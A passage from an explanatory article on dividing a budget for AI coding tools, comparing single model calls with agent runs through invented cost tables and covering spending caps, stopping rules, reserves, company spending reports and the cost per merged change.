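| Single call on a new bug | $0.12 | 0.30 | 2.5 |
| Agent after a failed single call | $0.86 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Agent in place of a single call | $0.74 | 0.40 | 0.54 |

With 1,000 bugs and $300, the team first makes a single call on every bug, which costs $120 and fixes 300. The remaining $180 pays for 209 agent runs on the failures, which fix about 119 more, for a total of about 419. If the team spent everything on agents, it could attempt only 348 bugs and would fix about 244.

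A second single call may be better value than an agent. In the earlier variant where the single call can never fix half of the bugs, a second round on the 700 failures costs $84 and fixes 120, or 1.4 fixes per dollar. Spending the remaining $96 on agents would bring the total to about 474 fixed bugs instead of 419. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the general formula for attempts bought in advance. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, one more attempt after k others adds p × (1 − p)^k expected solutions. Because these gains shrink with every attempt, always buying the attempt with the largest gain is optimal if all attempts cost the same, as *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) points out.

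### When checking costs money or bugs differ in value

Paying for human review out of the same $300 reverses the order. The table shows the expected number of fixes.

| Plan for $300 (invented figures) | Free, perfect checker | $10 human check of every attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Single calls, then agents on failures | 419 | about 12 |
| Agents only | 244 | about 19 |
| Single calls only, one per bug | 300, with $180 left over | about 9 |

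With human checks, the agents-only plan costs $270 for reviews and $23 for the model, and leaves 973 bugs untouched. If a free test suite screened out bad patches before anyone read them, the total would rise to about 27 fixes with agents or 29 with single calls, so in this case the tests matter more than the choice of method.

When some bugs are more severe than others, a team gets more value from its agent runs by using them on the severe failures first. Suppose that fixing any of 50 severe bugs is worth $500 and fixing any of the other 950 is worth $5. If the team spread its 209 agent runs evenly over the 700 failures, about ten would go to severe bugs, and 21 of the 50 would be fixed. If the severe failures came first, 35 of the 50 would be fixed. The cost and the total of 419 fixes would stay the same, but the fixes would be worth about $6,900 more.

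More items may pass the severity rule than the team can afford, so it also has to rank them, and the ranking matters more when the budget is smaller. With only $60, the team should run agents on the severe failures before it tries single calls on most of the ordinary bugs. This fixes 35 severe bugs and 60 ordinary ones. Spending the $60 on single calls alone would fix 150 bugs, but only 15 severe ones, even if those came first.

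### Measuring before dividing

The ranking is reliable only if the estimated success rates and costs are accurate. Khosravi and Huo argue that estimating quality is the hard part, because ordinary solvers handle the rest. They say a company's usage records are misleading because a cheap model may look good after receiving easier requests, and because the recorded score may not measure what the company wants. Running both methods on the same random sample of items removes the first error but not the second. For a software team, the second error might be a test suite that accepts fixes a maintainer would reject.

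In a replay of a benchmark in which every model had answered every question, choosing models from the poor estimates in raw usage records gave an average quality of 0.480, while choosing from the true scores gave 0.526. Choosing from the raw records also used only $3,109 of the $4,557 allowed per million requests, because it sent work to cheap models that did it badly. On 150 freelance software jobs from the benchmark SWE-Lancer, choosing models by the observable quality figures earned about $1,000 more than using the best single model. Knowing in advance which model would succeed on each job would have added another $35,000. No real team could know that, so the $35,000 is an upper limit on what better information is worth.

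A team doesn't need exact figures if the same plan is best at every plausible value. Khosravi and Huo's test is to find the best plan from the estimates, then lower the figures for the chosen options, raise those for the alternatives, and find the best plan again. If it is the same plan, the team can stop measuring. Suppose a pilot on 50 past bugs finds that the single call fixes 30% and the agent 70%, each with a margin of error of about 13 points. Even if the true rates were 17% and 83%, starting with single calls would fix about 336 of the 1,000 bugs and using only agents about 289, so starting with single calls would still be the better plan.

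The plan is more sensitive to cost. If the agent costs $1.00 on the bugs that the single call fails to fix, as in the earlier example, the $180 buys 180 runs instead of 209, and the total falls from 419 to about 403. In the benchmark replays, the best plan generally stayed the best despite larger errors in the quality figures when the budget was tight, because a tight budget already ruled out many of the expensive options. But when Khosravi and Huo used the scoring error they had measured on a real recommendation log, the evidence was enough to settle only one of 210 cases.

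### Caps and stopping rules

A cap on each item keeps one hard bug from using up the money for the others. *R³-Bench* (2026) describes a case in which DeepSeek-Chat had ten actions to share among six programming problems. It used all ten on one problem, fixing one local error after another, and solved none. The best division would have solved four problems with eight actions. This is only one case, but it suggests that the harness should divide the budget instead of leaving that to the agent.

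Caps also lower the success rate. The best measurement of this trade-off is in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues, 2026), where a 30-billion-parameter open model tried to repair 136 short Python functions, four times each, with and without a cap equal to the cost of about two attempts.

| | No cap | Cap of about two attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Functions fixed | 73.5% | 53.5% |
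| Tokens per run | 10,088 | 630 |
| Tokens per fixed function | 13,720 | 1,179 |

The cap lowered the fix rate by 20 points and cut the tokens used per fix by a factor of about twelve. A quarter of the uncapped runs continued until they hit a safety limit of 40,000 tokens, which explains most of the difference in token use. Each extra fix gained by removing the cap took about 47,000 tokens. A tight cap therefore suits a team with thousands of waiting bugs, but not a team with 50 bugs and money to spare. The exact trade-off probably won't carry over to large codebases, where an agent has to use tokens to find the code before it can attempt a fix.

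The researchers first planned to set the cap at a percentile of past spending, but this was too low to cover even one model call on 7 of 11 trial tasks. They switched to multiples of the cost of one attempt. Their harness also estimated the cost of each call beforehand and stopped the run if the call would push spending over the cap, which prevents most overspending.

Telling agents their budget cap helped no more than adding an unrelated sentence of the same length to the prompt. Agents that knew the cap fixed 57.9% of the functions, compared with 60.7% for agents given the unrelated sentence. Both groups did better than agents with no extra sentence (53.5%), so without this comparison, the gain would have seemed to come from knowing the cap.

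*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) reports a much larger benefit for agents working on whole codebases. Showing them how many of their 50 tool calls remained raised the resolve rate from 36.8% to 55.4%, with about the same number of calls. The comparison was with a plain agent, so part of the gain may be a placebo effect, but the 18.6-point gain is well above the 7.2 points that Nabi and colleagues found for an unrelated sentence. An agent can also count tool calls more easily than tokens. Displaying the remaining calls is worth trying because it costs almost nothing, but the harness should enforce the limit either way.

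Elaborate stopping rules may not add much to a token cap. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) replayed recorded agent runs with a limit of 75,000 tokens and compared a trained predictor of failure with random restarts. The predictor did better by at most 1.98 percentage points, and the gain came from choosing which tasks to stop rather than distinguishing good attempts from bad ones on the same task. Early termination based on past cases has done better in work by Guo and colleagues, but it requires a store of solved bugs. A simpler rule is to stop after several attempts in a row without improvement in the test results.

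The team also needs a limit on total spending per day or week, with an alert well before the limit. Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO was out at dinner when he caught his AI agent*, reports that Branden Jenkins, head of the software company Maxio, found an agent had wasted $1,000 in tokens over one weekend. At the invented price, $1,000 would pay for more than 1,100 agent runs. A cap per item would not have helped if the agent kept starting new items.

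### A reserve, and a rule for what's left

Bugs arrive throughout the month, so the team can't rank them all on the first day. It may spend the whole budget on ordinary bugs before a severe one appears. In the example with 50 severe bugs, trying a single call on each and then an agent on those it didn't fix cost about $36. The number of severe bugs will vary, and 65 would cost about $47, so the team could reserve $50 of its $300 for them. In the last days of the month, it can spend what is left on ordinary bugs that single calls didn't fix. This delays about 33 ordinary fixes but loses few of them.

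The $300 plan leaves 581 bugs unfixed. The agent never tried 491 of them, and running it on those would cost $422 and fix about 281. These 491 should go into next month's ranking. The agent tried and failed to fix the other 90, so running it on them again is probably poor value until the team has a better model or more information about the bugs. At $60 an hour and an hour per bug, an engineer would cost $5,400 for all 90, or 18 times the model budget. It makes sense to give the engineer the 15 severe ones, for $900, and to close or postpone any bug worth less than the engineer's time.

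### What companies have spent

These controls matter more now that the price of coding tools depends on use. The research and advisory firm Gartner (2026) describes a shift from fixed fees per user to charges for consumption, and finds that many sellers don't explain clearly how they count tokens. Some sellers combine a fixed fee with charges for use. According to 张's article *从"Token竞赛"到"Token节流"* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, Microsoft charges for its Copilot Cowork agent by use, on top of a licence that starts at $30 a month, and Anthropic had already introduced a similar scheme for business customers.

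Uber used up its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, after encouraging use with a leaderboard. Its chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, told The Information that the budget "is blown away already" (Tech Newsday, *Uber's AI coding push is blowing past budgets as usage surges*, 2026). Bloomberg then reported a limit of $1,500 a month per employee for each coding tool (quoted in Willison, *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs*, 2026). Willison thinks the overrun was unsurprising, because Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone could have predicted how popular coding agents would become.

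By August, Uber's cost per token had fallen, although four times as many employees were using the most advanced tools. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* that Naga, in a post on X, credited better caching, different default models and letting engineers see their own costs. But Naga did not disclose total spending, which can rise while the price per token falls. Rogelberg cites a brief from the consulting firm Bain, which found that token costs halved in a year while consumption grew by 450%. Together, those figures would mean that spending rose to about 2.75 times its earlier level.

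Anthropic's figures, which El-Ramly cites, put Claude Code at about $13 per developer per active day, or $150 to $250 a month, with most users under $30 on any active day. Uber's limit is six to ten times that monthly figure, so it probably affects only the heaviest users. Among customers of Ramp, a company that manages business spending, the top 1% spend about $90,000 a year per employee on AI, while the median customer spends $136. 龙's *Token狂欢退潮后的企业现实*, another Wallstreetcn article, takes the Ramp figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which concluded from talks with more than 50 companies that the press had exaggerated the problem.

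Gartner predicts that by 2028 AI coding will cost more than the average developer's salary, but its announcement gives no supporting calculation. At $250 a month, a developer's AI use costs $3,000 a year, and that cost would have to grow more than thirtyfold to match a $100,000 salary. But companies like those in Ramp's top 1% are already near that level.

Most of the companies SemiAnalysis spoke to have hard spending limits. An aerospace manufacturer allows $250 a month per person, Workday and Stripe allow about $2,000, and a travel technology company allows tens of thousands of dollars for some roles. At the manufacturer, some heavy users reached the limit within four days. A limit per person controls the total, but it divides the money by headcount instead of by the value of the work. One large American airline comes closer to the allocation rule by tying token budgets to each project's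 expected revenue. A project expected to earn $10 million might get $1 million for all its costs, and the team decides how much of that to spend on tokens.

### What an engineer's token spending measures

Some companies have treated high token use as a sign of productivity. The best test of that idea, a study by Agarwal and colleagues at JetBrains, tracked the weekly token use and commits (saved code changes) of 404 engineers for five weeks in the summer of 2026. Engineers made only about 10% more commits in weeks when they used twice as many tokens as usual. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, token use at the 90th percentile was 39 to 240 times that at the 10th percentile.

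Differences between engineers explained 79% of the variation in weekly token use in the sample, and the heaviest users stayed largely the same from week to week. Between 3% and about 40% of spending had no link to that week's commits. Some of this may be waste, but some may have gone to work that commits don't capture. Technical staff reported using coding agents for something other than coding, such as research, planning or data analysis, in 89% of their assessments of the agents.

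Because spending and commits are only weakly linked, the average cost per commit may be a poor guide to dividing a budget. A hypothetical engineer who spends $200 a month and makes 32 commits averages $6.25 per commit. If doubling the spending caused 10% more commits, the second $200 would bring about three more, at roughly $62 each, or ten times the average. However, the engineers studied chose how much to use the agents, so the study's results can't show what would happen if a company raised or cut their budgets.

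Agarwal and colleagues recommend lowering the cost of each call, through caching, shorter context and cheaper models for routine work, before capping each person's spending. The heaviest third of users accounted for 79% of all tokens, and a cap would cut their useful work along with any waste. Past spending helps a company forecast who will need the most, because five-week totals ranked engineers consistently. But the budget needs revising when a new model comes out. At JetBrains, engineers used about 45% more tokens for the same number of commits in weeks when they used a newly released model.

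### Cost per merged change

Many companies track their AI spending per merged change, meaning a code change that the team has accepted into the project. This figure is easy to calculate and closer to useful work than a token count. Analytics companies report it as the return on AI spending, and by their figures the return is falling. Agarwal and colleagues cite the vendor Jellyfish, which found that the heaviest 10% of users merged nearly three times as many changes per week as the lightest 10%, at about 300 times the cost per change. Another vendor, Weave, found that merged output per dollar fell by about 70% during 2026.

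Those figures are hard to interpret. The ratio counts changes that people wrote by hand as if the AI had produced them, and it counts research that never leads to a change as pure cost. It also tends to fall in busy weeks. In the JetBrains data, a week with twice the usual commits had about 40% fewer tokens per commit, whether or not the engineer was using the agent any better. Like any average, the ratio also doesn't show what additional spending would achieve.

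A more serious fault is that a merged change may be wrong. In the earlier example of lax tests, 6 of every 100 attempts pass with a wrong fix. If the team merges everything that passes, 100 attempts with the single call cost $12 and yield 30 merged changes, or $0.40 each, while 100 attempts with the agent cost $86 and yield 70, or $1.23 each. But a fifth of the single call's merged changes are wrong, compared with about 9% of the agent's. If each wrong change later costs the team $100 in repairs, the total cost per correct fix is $25.50 with the single call and $10.72 with the agent. The agent becomes cheaper per correct fix once a wrong change costs more than about $5.40.

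*Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) proposes counting only "production-qualified" changes, which have passed every review, test, security and deployment check required for their level of risk. Costs would include computing, testing, review, security checks, rework and incidents as well as tokens. The paper reviews other work and doesn't test this measure, but it cites evidence that counting output at earlier stages overstates it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and found that coding agents, together with the AI tools that preceded them, raised commits by 180% but software releases by only 30%.

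Even this count misses defects that appear after release, so a team should revisit it after a month or two, subtract the changes it had to reverse or repair, and add the cost of the repairs. It can then compare methods on similar items, such as small bugs with clear reports, so that no method looks better only because it got easier work.
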